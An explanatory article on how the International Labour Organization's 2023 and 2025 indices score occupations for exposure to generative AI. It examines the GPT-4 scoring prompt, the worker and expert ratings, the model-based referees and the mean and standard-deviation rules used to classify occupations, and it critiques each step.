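# How the ILO Studies Score Occupations for Exposure to Generative AI

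## The 2023 study: how GPT-4 scored the tasks of every occupation

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, has published two global indices of how far generative AI could take over the tasks in each occupation. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code on request. ILO researchers Pawel Gmyrek, Janine Berg and David Bescond built the first index in *Generative AI and jobs* (August 2023), using scores from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A larger team that included Gmyrek and Berg rebuilt it in *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025) with the help of a survey of workers.

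Both indices treat a job as a set of tasks. A secretary, for example, types letters and greets visitors, and software may be able to do the first well but not the second. Researchers therefore score each task and average the scores for the occupation. The average measures exposure, which is how far a technology could technically perform or assist the occupation's tasks. It does not forecast job loss, a point Berg (2024) shortened to "Exposure ≠ Impact" in the slides *Generative AI and jobs*.

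The tasks come from ISCO-08, the 2008 edition of the International Standard Classification of Occupations. The classification sorts jobs by their tasks and duties, according to Eurostat's *International standard classification of occupations (ISCO)* (2024). Its ten major groups have one-digit codes and divide into 43 groups with two-digit codes, then 130 with three-digit codes, then 436 occupations with four-digit codes. For example, primary school teachers (2341) fall under primary school and early childhood teachers (234), which is part of teaching professionals (23), a division of professionals (2).

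Many automation studies instead use O\*NET, a US government database that describes occupations in finer detail, but as they exist in the United States. The ILO wrote the ISCO tasks to fit an occupation in any country. Many national surveys also count workers by ISCO code, so researchers can combine the scores with the number of workers in each occupation, as *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) does with the ILO's later scores. Job advertisements, another common source, would miss most hiring in countries where few employers recruit online.

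### From occupations to tasks

The official ISCO-08 documentation lists 3,123 tasks, with between 4 and 14 for most occupations. According to the 2025 journal version of *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond), the researchers behind the 2023 index wrote a Python script that went through this list and sent queries to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets programs use the model. The whole project took about 25,000 queries and cost about $600, paid from an OpenAI research credit.

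Before asking for any scores, the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could describe the occupations in the classification. They gave it the code and title of each occupation and asked for a definition of about 100 words and a skill level from 1 to 4. The answers largely agreed with the official definitions and often contained more detail. But the researchers think GPT-4's training data probably included ISCO, O\*NET and the European equivalent, so a good definition may show only that the model had learned from those documents. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-4 can judge what software could do.

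Next they had GPT-4 write ten typical tasks for each of the 436 occupations, which gave a second list of 4,360 tasks. They fixed the number at ten because GPT-4 had probably been trained on the ISCO lists, and a fixed number made it harder for the model to reproduce them. They also wanted the same number of tasks per occupation so that the occupation averages would be easier to compare, since on the official list one average may be based on 4 tasks and another on 14.

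The researchers also used the second list, GPT-4's, for the three armed forces occupations, because ISCO-08 gives no tasks for them. They dropped six leftover categories, such as "Sales Workers Not Elsewhere Classified", which are too mixed to have typical tasks and have none in the official documentation.

### The scoring prompt

GPT-4 then scored both lists, one task at a time. The researchers settled on the prompt after several rounds of adjustment. They assigned the model the role of "a skills and AI specialist" and gave it the text of the task, the four-digit code of the occupation, and whether the job was in a high-income or a low-income country. They then told it, "Provide a score of potential automation of this task with GPT technology". The model had to give a single number between 0 and 1, with a justification on the next line.

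The prompt did not define what a score of 0.5 means. It could mean that GPT-4 can do half of the work in a task, halve the time a person needs, or has an even chance of doing the whole task alone. A task's score can depend on which meaning is used. For example, if a model drafts a contract in seconds but a lawyer must still check every clause, the model may save half the lawyer's hours but be unable to complete any of the work alone.

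Other researchers gave their raters more guidance. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), the US study by Eloundou and colleagues whose method the ILO team adapted, raters judged whether a language model would cut the time for a task by at least half without loss of quality (*AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a study of British jobs, asked models to distribute probabilities across four categories of exposure. The ILO team divided its scale into bands only to sort the results: very low exposure below 0.25, low up to 0.5, medium up to 0.75 and high above that. GPT-4 had no instructions about these bands when it scored the tasks.

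The prompt also leaves out the occupation's title, though it includes the four-digit code. GPT-4 had both in the earlier test of definitions, so that test does not show that the model could recognise an occupation from the code alone. This may affect the scores of tasks that could belong to several jobs, such as "Determining most appropriate route".

The separate runs for rich and poor countries produced such similar scores that Gmyrek and colleagues kept only the high-income set and applied it everywhere. This similarity is weak evidence that technical feasibility is much the same across countries, because the researchers changed only the word "high" to "low" and left the task itself as it was, while real jobs with the same title differ more than that. A later study by the ILO and the World Bank, summarised by eTrade for all, found that the mix of tasks within jobs is one of the main reasons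 exposure differs between developing and advanced countries.

### A worked example: primary school teachers

The paper prints scores for five of the ten official tasks of primary school teachers, for a high-income country.

| Official task (shortened) | Score | GPT-4's justification, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing lesson plans | 0.60 | It can help to write plans and make suggestions from the curriculum; the teacher's expertise and sense of pupils' needs still matter |
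| Instructing children | 0.30 | It can supply materials and adaptive lessons; young children need a teacher's presence, emotional connection and quick adjustment |
| Maintaining discipline | 0.15 | It can help with monitoring and feedback; enforcing rules takes a person in the room |
| Planning and conducting activities such as sports and excursions | 0.25 | It can contribute ideas and plans; it cannot physically run the activity |
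| Taking part in staff meetings | 0.15 | It can suggest agendas and summarise discussion; it cannot replace the exchange between colleagues |

The scores are in a sensible order, with work on paper highest and work that depends on being in a room with children or colleagues low. It is less clear what they measure, because the researchers asked about automation, yet all five justifications describe help for a teacher who stays in charge. The score of 0.60 for lesson plans seems closer to a general impression of how useful GPT-4 would be. It cannot mean that the model would write six plans in ten by itself.

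The justifications are also less trustworthy than they sound. The prompt required the score first and the reason on the next line, and a language model generates text in order. GPT-4 had therefore already fixed the score when it began writing the reason, so the reason may be a plausible explanation fitted to the score afterwards.

The researchers scored each occupation by taking the unweighted average of its task scores. The five scores above average 0.29. (The full figure for teachers uses all ten tasks.) The researchers had to weight tasks equally because surveys in most countries do not record how long workers spend on each task, and the O\*NET data that would help cover only the United States. Weighting tasks by time can change a score noticeably. For a teacher who spent 40 per cent of the week on lesson plans and divided the rest evenly among the other four tasks, the average would rise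 to 0.37.

### How the researchers checked the scores

Gmyrek and colleagues write that they approached the scores with scepticism, and they ran several checks. In one, they picked five tasks at random from the official list and had GPT-4 score each of them 100 times. The average scores were 0.06 for cutting and washing hair, 0.11 for monitoring equipment that cleans metal before electroplating, 0.64 for keeping a physiotherapist's patient records, and 0.73 for both verifying financial documents and maintaining library records. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the repeated scores spread around their average, was between 0.03 and 0.05 for every task.

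That spread is narrow but can still matter near a threshold. The researchers call a task highly exposed when it scores above 0.75, and two of the five tasks averaged just below that, so a single run could put either of them above or below it. The main index uses single runs, since scoring both lists once for each income setting takes nearly 15,000 queries and a second round would have exceeded the total of 25,000.

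In another check, GPT-4 scored more than 7,500 job titles from national labour force surveys, without task descriptions. The researchers grouped the titles into the 436 occupations, and the results closely matched the averages of the task scores.

GPT-4 tended to give higher scores to the tasks it had written itself than to the official ones. The researchers attributed this to wording, since the official tasks are more specific and GPT-4's are more generic. For teachers, for example, the official task of planning and conducting activities with children scored 0.25. GPT-4's nearest equivalent, working with other staff to organise events, scored 0.55 because its description left out taking the children on outings such as museum visits. The researchers based their results on the official tasks, which tie directly to ILO employment statistics and were also the more cautious choice, but the scores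 still depend partly on how each task was phrased.

### Why repeatable scores can still be wrong

All these checks compare GPT-4 only with itself. If the model learned something false from its training data about what software can do in a pharmacy or a warehouse, the same mistake would appear in all 100 runs, and probably in the scores for job titles too. A small standard deviation shows that chance has little effect on the scores. Researchers can remove most of that chance with a setting, as *Nine Raters, One Index* did in one run of a later OpenAI model, but this does not make the scores more accurate. It is also hard to say what the correct score for a task would be, because nobody defined 0.5.

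Some of the scores look wrong. The paper lists photocopying and faxing documents, addressing envelopes by hand, and choosing fishing grounds and plotting a course with compass and charts as highly exposed tasks, each with a score of 0.80. A language model cannot address an envelope by hand. Even if an office with good software has fewer envelopes to address, that would not justify the score, because the prompt was about automating tasks, not about tasks disappearing.

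*A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024), a later ILO paper, compared GPT-4's ratings of the prestige and social value of 580 occupations with those of people in the United Kingdom. The two sets of ratings correlated highly, but GPT-4's were higher overall, and they were far too high or too low for many occupations, especially new digital jobs and stigmatised ones. Because these were ratings of prestige and social value, the size of the errors does not carry over to automation. The pattern is still a reason for caution, because a high correlation means only that two raters put things in a similar order. The 2023 index uses fixed cut-offs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a rater who scores too high throughout will put some tasks above a cut-off they should fall below, even if the order is perfect.

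The 2023 study collected no human ratings of its own and relies on two other kinds of evidence that GPT-4's scores are accurate. First, the authors manually reviewed the 3,123 official tasks and found no bias in one direction. Typing and similar tasks consistently scored above 0.7, and tasks that need manual dexterity consistently scored low. Second, the study cites Eloundou and colleagues, who had reported close agreement between GPT-4 and human experts. That agreement is some evidence that GPT-4 can rate tasks sensibly, but it concerned American tasks and a differently worded question, so it does not test the ILO's prompt.

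### An upper bound, and on what

The authors respond to these doubts by saying that their scores probably err on the high side. They describe the result as an upper bound on exposure and give several reasons.

The authors first warn that GPT-4's scores may overstate what technology can do. The scores resemble those of AI experts, and the authors cite a forecasting study in which technical experts tended to overstate technology's abilities. GPT-4 was also almost certainly trained on earlier automation research, which had a record of overstatement. Some of that research gave garment workers a high chance of displacement, yet people still sew most clothes because soft fabric is hard for machines to handle and stitching takes skill. The authors add that a single list of tasks cannot capture the differences in what people with the same job title do, and that these differences can make an occupation's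 true exposure lower than its score.

Their other reasons concern obstacles to using generative AI. The prompt covers only technical feasibility, not whether a workplace has electricity and internet access, whether its staff have the digital skills, or whether the software costs less than the labour it would replace. The authors also applied the scores for high-income countries to every country, although poorer countries face more of these obstacles.

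The arguments about use are strong, but they concern how much of the exposure will turn into actual change at work, not whether the scores overstate what GPT-4 could technically do. Only the argument from optimism bears on the second question, and it rests on analogy. It also concerns the general level of the scores, so GPT-4 may still have rated some individual tasks too low. The bound, if it holds, applies only to the technology of 2023. The authors did not try to predict later models and expected better ones to expose more jobs. *AI Exposure Scores* makes a similar complaint about the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which likewise date from 2023 and divide jobs into separate tasks.

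### Clerical work stands apart

Given these reservations, the researchers relied on broad comparisons between the major groups rather than on single scores. They first grouped the highest-scoring tasks by meaning. Another OpenAI model turned each task into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, and a standard clustering method sorted the lists into five sets, which GPT-4 then named. The sets cover administration and communication, customer service, record keeping, information processing and language services, and answering inquiries. Most of this is office work, and the count by occupation shows the same pattern.

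About 24 per cent of clerical support workers' tasks are highly exposed and another 58 per cent have medium exposure, so 82 per cent lie above the middle of the scale. No other major group has more than 4 per cent of its tasks highly exposed or more than 25 per cent at the medium level. These are shares of listed tasks, not of hours worked. ISCO-08 lists only 163 clerical tasks, so 24 per cent is about 39 tasks.

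The 24 per cent figure is less reliable than the 82 per cent. Many of the highly exposed tasks printed in the paper score exactly 0.80, so slightly lower scores would have moved them into the medium band without changing the 82 per cent. The gap between clerical work and everything else is much less likely to come from scoring errors, since GPT-4 would have had to misjudge office tasks badly while getting the rest about right. The authors call the result striking "even assuming large margins of error", which seems fair for the comparison between groups. But that comparison doesn't show what will happen to any one occupation, which depends on whether its exposed tasks make up nearly all of the job or are mixed with others that still need a person.

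## The 2025 study: checking and rebuilding the scores with human judgments

For the second index, the ILO worked with NASK, a Polish state research institute for digital technology. The team started with Poland's national classification of occupations, which subdivides ISCO-08's categories using two extra digits. It lists 2,541 occupations and 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many tasks as ISCO-08, and the Polish labour ministry keeps it up to date. Gmyrek and colleagues also thought Poland was a reasonable choice because it lies between the richest countries and the emerging economies and has widespread internet access.

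The 2025 study first repeated the 2023 approach on this longer list with three models available at the end of 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5. This time it defined the ends of the scale. A score of 0 meant that generative AI could not automate the task, and 1 meant that it could do the task with no human operator.

All three models gave clerical tasks high scores but disagreed on other tasks. Gemini scored most tasks below 0.25 or above 0.6, while the two OpenAI models used more of the scale but still differed from each other. The researchers found it hard to judge which model to follow, so they used human judgments.

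### The worker survey

Nobody could survey people about 29,753 tasks, so the researchers drew a sample of 2,861. They set its size separately for each major group, which gave 256 of the 768 clerical tasks and 368 of the 8,715 professional ones. Through an online panel they recruited 1,640 people working in Poland. Each person rated tasks from their own major group, so managers rated managers' tasks and machine operators rated machine operators' tasks. The plan was 35 tasks per person and 20 ratings per task. (The questionnaire in the annex has 15 tasks per person, but the 57,400 answers collected come to 35 each.)

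Respondents first read a short description of what generative AI can do, such as translating, writing code and making images. For each task, they moved a slider from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential) or chose "I don't know". They also said whether they did a similar task in their own job. The researchers removed 105 people who had rated fewer than half of their tasks, and then removed the remaining "don't know" answers. That left 1,535 people and 52,558 ratings, about 18 per task.

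Welding with various methods and machines received an average rating of 0.43 after conversion to the 0 to 1 scale, which is surprisingly high for software that produces text and images. Some respondents may have been thinking of welding robots, because the sample question in the paper asks what "artificial intelligence" can automate, although the slider labels refer to generative AI. Others may also have guessed. If unsure people put the slider almost anywhere, their average ends up near the middle.

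### Experts, and two models as referees

The researchers next asked experts to check 608 of the 2,861 tasks. To select the 608, the researchers grouped tasks with similar meanings and survey scores and took one to five from each group, so that they could later apply corrections to similar tasks. The experts came from the ILO, its partner organisations, NASK and the Polish labour ministry. The researchers chose them for their knowledge of labour markets and workplaces rather than AI design, because they still expected technical experts to overstate what technology can do.

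The experts saw each task with its average survey score and either kept that score or entered a new one. They consistently lowered the scores for craft workers, machine operators and farmers, cutting welding, for example, from 0.43 to 0.05. In clerical and professional work, they raised some scores and lowered others.

GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 each received the workers' and experts' scores and proposed a final score with a justification. The researchers then averaged the two proposals. They worried that the models would automatically side with the experts, so they described the workers as having practical knowledge of the work and the experts as having "more theoretical knowledge of technology and labour markets". They also instructed the models to consider the task itself and the current abilities of generative AI, not just choose the midpoint between the two scores.

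The authors print six examples from among the largest revisions:

| Task (shortened) | Workers | Experts | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding with various methods and machines | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Running a card game | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Installing robots at new workstations | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Organising themed activities for different age groups | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Estimating a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
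| Keeping records of classes with children | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

In every row, the final score is at least as close to the experts' score as to the workers'. For welding, that was clearly right. But the neutral descriptions may not have hidden much from GPT-4o. It called the experts' score "revised" in three of the six justifications, so it apparently had some sign of which score was meant to correct the other.

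The two models' proposals correlated at 0.96 and differed by more than 0.2 on only three tasks. GPT-4o and Gemini had agreed far less when scoring on their own, but this time both were given the same two human scores, and the study attributes the agreement to these reference scores. The correlation therefore shows that the models used the human scores in much the same way, but it isn't independent evidence that the results are correct.

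### From 608 tasks to every occupation

The other 2,253 tasks in the survey had no expert score. The same two models predicted final scores for them, using the adjusted scores of similar tasks in the same major group and score band as a guide. Their predictions correlated at 0.95, and the researchers again averaged them.

The researchers then used all 2,861 scores as a reference library for a predictor, which is GPT-4o with a long prompt. For each new task, the prompt includes the library's 50 highest-scoring tasks, its 50 lowest-scoring tasks and the 30 closest in meaning to the new task, all with their scores. For an ISCO-08 task about welding, for example, the prompt will probably include the Polish welding task and its score of 0.05. The researchers also considered fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the scores, but thought the library was too small.

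They applied the predictor to 3,265 task entries in ISCO-08, which cover 3,123 distinct tasks because some belong to more than one occupation. They then compared the results with the 2023 scores and identified 364 tasks whose scores had changed by more than 25 per cent of the 2023 value. The co-authors voted on which score was better, then used a group discussion to settle the 64 tasks on which they still disagreed. In the final index, welders and flame cutters average 0.13 across their tasks.

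This last review could find only errors that made the two indices disagree. If GPT-4 scored a task wrongly in 2023 and the new predictor made the same error, nobody would have looked at it. Read literally, the 25 per cent rule also allowed larger changes in high scores than in low ones. A task's score could fall from 0.80 to 0.60 without review, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.13 would trigger one.

After adding the reviewed scores as a second library, the team scored all 29,753 Polish tasks. Occupation averages from the Polish tasks correlated at 0.92 with those from the ISCO-08 tasks. The 2023 scores had depended partly on how each task was worded, but here occupations ranked similarly on both lists even though the tasks were written differently. Both sets of scores still rely on the same library, so an error there could affect both. The authors accept that one might question the exact scores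 in the library, but they claim that predictions made from it are stable.

### What the validation figures measure

To test the predictor, the researchers kept 20 per cent of the scored tasks out of its examples and had it predict their scores. For tasks that experts had reviewed, the predictions were off by 0.049 on average (the mean absolute error) and correlated with the library scores at 0.895. For tasks without an expert score, the average error was 0.068 and the correlation 0.796.

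These errors are small on a scale from 0 to 1, and random errors partly cancel out when task scores are averaged for an occupation. But the "correct" answers in this test were scores that GPT-4o and Gemini had produced in the earlier steps. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o can reproduce scores it helped to set, but not how far those scores are from the raw human ratings or from what software can do at a workplace. For tasks without expert scores, the target was also a prediction, and the authors say that repeating the prediction amplifies the original error.

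### How much human judgment is in the index?

Gmyrek called the index "a tool grounded in real-world jobs" in Associated Press of Pakistan's *1 in 4 jobs globally threatened by generative artificial intelligence* (2025). People contributed far more than in 2023, when the only human check was the authors' own review, but workers rated just under 10 per cent of the Polish tasks and experts about 2 per cent. No worker rated the ISCO-08 tasks behind the global index, and the authors report reviewing only 364 of those tasks by hand.

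The workers also had little experience with the technology. Half (50.1 per cent) had never used generative AI, and another 26 per cent used it only a few times a year. This seems to be typical of Polish workers rather than the result of a poor sample. In a separate survey of 2,168 workers, Troszyński, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy*, found that 46.3 per cent had used it at work at least once. *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* responds that respondents read an introduction to generative AI before rating anything, and that for physical tasks, knowing the work may matter more than knowing the software. The second point is reasonable in principle, but welding is a physical task and the workers' average score for it was far too high.

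Most workers didn't know the particular tasks either. For 91.5 per cent of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their jobs. A major group is very broad, so an accountant could be asked to rate an actor's task of developing an artistic concept for a role. The authors say they expected this because they drew only 368 tasks from the 8,715 that professionals do, and they treat the survey as a starting point for the later steps. That is fair, but they also told the two models that the workers had practical knowledge of the work, which overstates the knowledge behind most of these ratings.

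The researchers decided not to give more weight to people who used generative AI often or did similar tasks, because these subgroups were small and it was unclear whose ratings deserved more trust. For example, frequent users and people who expected AI to transform their occupation gave higher scores, but such expectations could reflect either knowledge or anxiety.

The experts saw the workers' average before giving their own ratings, so they may have stayed closer to it than they otherwise would have, an effect psychologists call anchoring. NASK's *How will generative AI affect the labour market?* describes "Delphi-style discussions" with the experts, but in a Delphi exercise, experts normally give their own estimates before they see the group's. The 2025 study does not address anchoring, though it notes that many of the experts' changes were substantial. The cut from 0.43 to 0.05 shows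 that anchoring did not stop the experts from correcting an obvious error, but it could matter more for office tasks, where scores of 0.5 and 0.65 may both look plausible. The study also reports no measure of how closely the experts agreed with one another.

To support letting models decide between the two groups, the authors cite the neutral descriptions, the written justifications and their own review of these, which found no significant inconsistencies. But as in 2023, a plausible justification does not show that the score is right. A simpler test would have been to rebuild the index from the expert scores alone and see which occupations moved.

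The human ratings probably helped most with physical work, where the experts lowered scores that made little sense. They give less reason to trust the scores for clerical and professional tasks, which matter most for the main results.

### What other studies of AI raters found

Research on other indices suggests that the ILO team was right not to rely on one model. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke and colleagues had nine models from three companies rate 1,100 combinations of 44 work activities and 25 British occupation groups. The models ranked the combinations similarly, with pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but disagreed much more about the level of exposure. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending on the model.

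Henseke and colleagues also measured how much different changes affect the ranking, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. Rerunning the same model gave 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Small changes to the prompt lowered consistency to 0.85, and switching between versions of Google's models lowered it to 0.75, about the same as switching between companies' models. The ILO's 2023 test of 100 repeated runs therefore covered the type of change that affects the ranking least.

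In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) found an even larger gap between models for American tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement fell as low as 57 per cent. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less exposed.

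The ILO's reference library is a sensible answer to this problem, because giving every model the same scored examples should bring the levels of their scores closer together. But the level of the whole index then depends on those examples, and so largely on the 608 tasks the experts reviewed. Extra context also doesn't necessarily make a model better at distinguishing between tasks. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) gave seven models news and research passages, facts about the workplace and a fixed way of reasoning. This mainly shifted the level of the scores and did little to improve the ranking.

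*Nine Raters, One Index* reports a consistency of 0.96 for the average of all nine models, against 0.75 for a single model. Averaging cannot remove an error that all nine share, but some evidence suggests that the ratings reflect more than shared errors. Workers in jobs with higher scores were more likely to report using AI, and activities with higher scores made up a larger share of people's conversations with Claude.

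*A Technological Construction of Society* compared GPT-4's ratings of occupations with those of people in the UK, and here too the ranking was more reliable than the scores themselves. Gmyrek and colleagues had 2,429 UK residents rate occupations from 0 to 100, with about half the participants rating prestige and the rest social value. They also had GPT-4 rate the full list 50 times as an average UK resident. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value, but they were higher on average, at 54.1 against 45.9 for prestige and 63.5 against 48.9 for social value.

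The correlation for clerical jobs was only 0.68 for prestige and 0.72 for social value, both the lowest of any major group. This may be partly because clerical jobs have similar prestige, which makes their exact order harder to match. A high overall correlation can therefore hide weaker agreement within the group of most interest, though these scores measure prestige and social value, not exposure.

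### Why clerical scores fell and software scores rose

The average score across occupations barely changed, from 0.30 in 2023 to 0.29 in 2025. Clerical occupations are still the most exposed, but many of their scores fell. In 2023, tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments scored as high as 0.9. Gmyrek and colleagues now consider those scores too optimistic, because two years of using the tools showed that such tasks still take substantial human effort.

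Scores rose for web and multimedia developers, database specialists and several financial and software occupations. The authors attribute this to progress in the technology. In 2023 people mostly saw language models as text generators, but by the end of 2024 the models could also handle images, audio and video, and had begun to carry out multi-step tasks in other software.

Both explanations are plausible, but the study cannot separate them from the change in method, because the researchers changed the models, the prompt and the reference scores at the same time. Of the three models, GPT-4o produced raw scores closest to the 2023 index, which suggests that a newer model alone would not have changed the overall results much.

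Task scores within an occupation are now closer together, and some of this change may also come from the new method and not from the jobs. Averaging the ratings of many people and then of two models tends to remove extreme values, and a predictor given 30 similar tasks is likely to give similar tasks similar scores. The method's effect on the spread matters because the ILO uses both the spread and the average to classify occupations.

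The scores also reflect the models of late 2024, and the authors call them a snapshot of exposure at the start of 2025. For their 2026 index, Mouchel and colleagues asked about an AI agent that can plan, browse the web and work in office software through the worker's own accounts. An update would need new reference scores as well as a new model, because a newer model does not automatically give higher ratings. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, average exposure was 0.40 with Gemini 1.5 Pro but 0.29 with the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro.

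## How the mean and standard deviation separate automation from augmentation

The ILO gives each occupation both a mean task score (μ) and a standard deviation (σ), which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean, because occupations with the same mean can have very different mixes of tasks. Suppose a clerk has four tasks that each score 0.5, while a technician has two tasks at 0.9 and two at 0.1. Both have a mean of 0.5, but σ is 0 for the clerk and 0.4 for the technician. Software could take over half of the technician's tasks almost completely and leave the rest to a person, whereas the clerk's tasks are all equally exposed.

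### The 2023 rules

In the 2023 study, Gmyrek and colleagues reasoned that an occupation with a high mean and a low standard deviation leaves few tasks for a person, and they called this automation potential. If the mean is low but the standard deviation is high, software can take over some tasks while a person still has to do the others, which they called augmentation potential. They named occupations with a high mean and a high standard deviation "the big unknown", and they classed those with a low mean and a low standard deviation as not affected.

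They wrote formulas for the two categories they cared about most:

- **Automation potential:** μ > 0.6 and μ − σ > 0.5
- **Augmentation potential:** μ < 0.4 and μ + σ > 0.5

Both formulas use 0.5, the middle of the scale, as a threshold. An occupation has automation potential only if a task scoring one standard deviation below the occupation's average is still in the upper half of the scale. It has augmentation potential only if its average is well below the upper half but a task scoring one standard deviation above that average reaches it. The authors left a gap between 0.4 and 0.6 to keep the two categories clearly apart.

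The five task scores printed for primary school teachers, for example, have a mean (μ) of 0.29 and differ from it by 0.31, 0.01, −0.14, −0.04 and −0.14. Squaring these differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives a σ of about 0.17. The sum μ + σ is 0.46, so on these five scores teachers fall just short of the threshold for augmentation potential. But the official list has ten tasks, and adding just one more with a score of 0.60 would raise the sum to 0.53.

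### The six categories of 2025

The "big unknown" category was hard to interpret, so in the 2025 study Gmyrek and colleagues replaced the old labels with four rising gradients of exposure and two categories below them. The examples come from the study's list of occupations.

| Category | Rule | Example | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | μ ≥ 0.6 and μ − σ ≥ 0.5 | Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 0.64 | 0.07 |
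| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ μ < 0.6 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Translators and interpreters | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ μ < 0.5 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Graphic and multimedia designers | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Gradient 1 | μ < 0.4 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Car, taxi and van drivers | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Minimal exposure | μ < 0.5 and μ + σ > 0.4 | Lawyers | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Not exposed | None of the above | Primary school teachers | 0.26 | 0.09 |

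For bookkeeping clerks, μ − σ is 0.57, which puts them in gradient 4. Drivers are in gradient 1 because their μ + σ is 0.28 + 0.23 = 0.51, while lawyers fall outside the gradients because theirs is only 0.45. The rules must be applied in order from the highest gradient down, because every occupation in gradients 1 and 2 also meets the condition for minimal exposure.

According to the ILO study, gradient 4 corresponds closely to the old automation potential and gradient 1 to the old augmentation potential. Of the 112 exposed occupations, 13 are in gradient 4, 38 in gradient 3, 44 in gradient 2 and 17 in gradient 1.

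The standard deviation has no effect on whether an occupation meets the criteria for gradient 3. Any occupation with a mean of at least 0.5 satisfies μ + σ ≥ 0.5, because σ cannot be negative. Gradient 3 is nevertheless described as having "high task variability". Librarians are in it with a σ of only 0.04, while contact centre salespersons, with a σ of 0.10, are in gradient 4, which is described as having "low task variability".

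The rules also fail to classify some possible occupations with high mean scores correctly. For example, an occupation with task scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 would have a mean of 0.64 and a σ of 0.28. Its μ − σ of 0.36 is too low for gradient 4, and its mean is too high for every other exposed category and for minimal exposure. It would therefore be labelled "Not Exposed", although software could do most of its tasks. This doesn't happen to any real occupation, since all 13 with a mean of 0.6 or more are in gradient 4. General office clerks come close, because their mean of 0.60 and σ of 0.10 put them exactly on the threshold for gradient 4.

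The lower boundary is more of a problem in practice. Telecommunications engineering technicians have a mean of 0.45 but count as minimally exposed because their σ is only 0.04, while drivers count as exposed with a mean of 0.28. Hotel managers and university teachers both have a mean of 0.37, and hotel managers are in gradient 1 only because their σ is 0.13 and not 0.12. A difference of 0.01 doesn't mean much when the predictor's average error on a single task was at least 0.049, even if some of that error cancels out across an occupation.

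### Does a wide spread mean augmentation?

Both ILO studies scored tasks for automation, but neither measured how much software would help a person who keeps doing a task. They infer augmentation from the mix of high and low scores. This is a reasonable guess about what happens to a job when software takes over part of it, but it requires assumptions about time and staffing.

Equal weighting of tasks can also put an occupation in the wrong category. For the teacher who spends 40 per cent of the week on lesson plans, weighting the five printed scores by time raises μ + σ from 0.46 to 0.56. The scores then comfortably meet the 2023 rule for augmentation potential, which they just missed under equal weighting. For drivers, equal weighting probably makes μ + σ too high, because they spend most of their time driving and the wide spread of their scores suggests that a few smaller duties score far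 higher. Gmyrek and colleagues accept equal weighting as a limitation and suggest borrowing weights from O\*NET or asking workers how much each task matters.

Partial automation can also eliminate jobs. If software takes over a fifth of the work of each of five employees, four can do what is left. The ILO paper acknowledges that even partial automation could reduce demand for occupations in the higher gradients unless those jobs take on new tasks. It adds that the remaining tasks may not make up a job anyone wants to do.

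Their more hopeful reply is the history of bank tellers. Cash machines took over routine withdrawals in the 1990s, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and needed tellers for advice and more complex service. This shows that an occupation can survive losing one of its most typical tasks. It also depended on banks wanting more branches, which no set of task scores could have predicted. (Tellers are now in gradient 3, with a mean of 0.58.)

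Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give a more general economic argument for looking at the spread. They contrast the automatic telephone exchange, which displaced operators who had few other tasks, with a tool that only files expense reports for academic economists. Workers who lose one narrow task can put the time into their other tasks and may become more productive, which can soften or even reverse the fall in demand for them.

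Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, provide the best test of this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*. They used résumés and job advertisements to identify the AI applications American firms built between 2010 and 2023, then compared descriptions of those applications with each occupation's O\*NET tasks. Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in many ways, so the researchers used a source of variation outside the firms' control, namely growth in the number of AI graduates from the universities where each firm had traditionally hired.

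When an occupation's mean exposure rose by one standard deviation (measured across the jobs in the data), its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 per cent over five years. When the concentration of exposure in a few tasks rose by a similar amount, that share increased by about 7.5 per cent. The effects on total employment were modest because firms that adopted AI also grew.

These results support the ILO's decision to look at both the mean and the standard deviation, and ILO researchers cite them for that purpose. They don't support particular cut-offs at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, because the effects are gradual. The data also mostly predate generative AI and cover applications that firms built, while the ILO scores what the technology could do in principle.

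The evidence on spread is weaker for generative AI. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) used eight models to score 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service vacancies. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure was associated with 10.4 per cent fewer postings for a typical occupation. A wider spread was associated with more postings, as the theory predicts, but this association was not statistically significant in the main analyses. The study is observational, so it does not show that AI caused the fall in postings.

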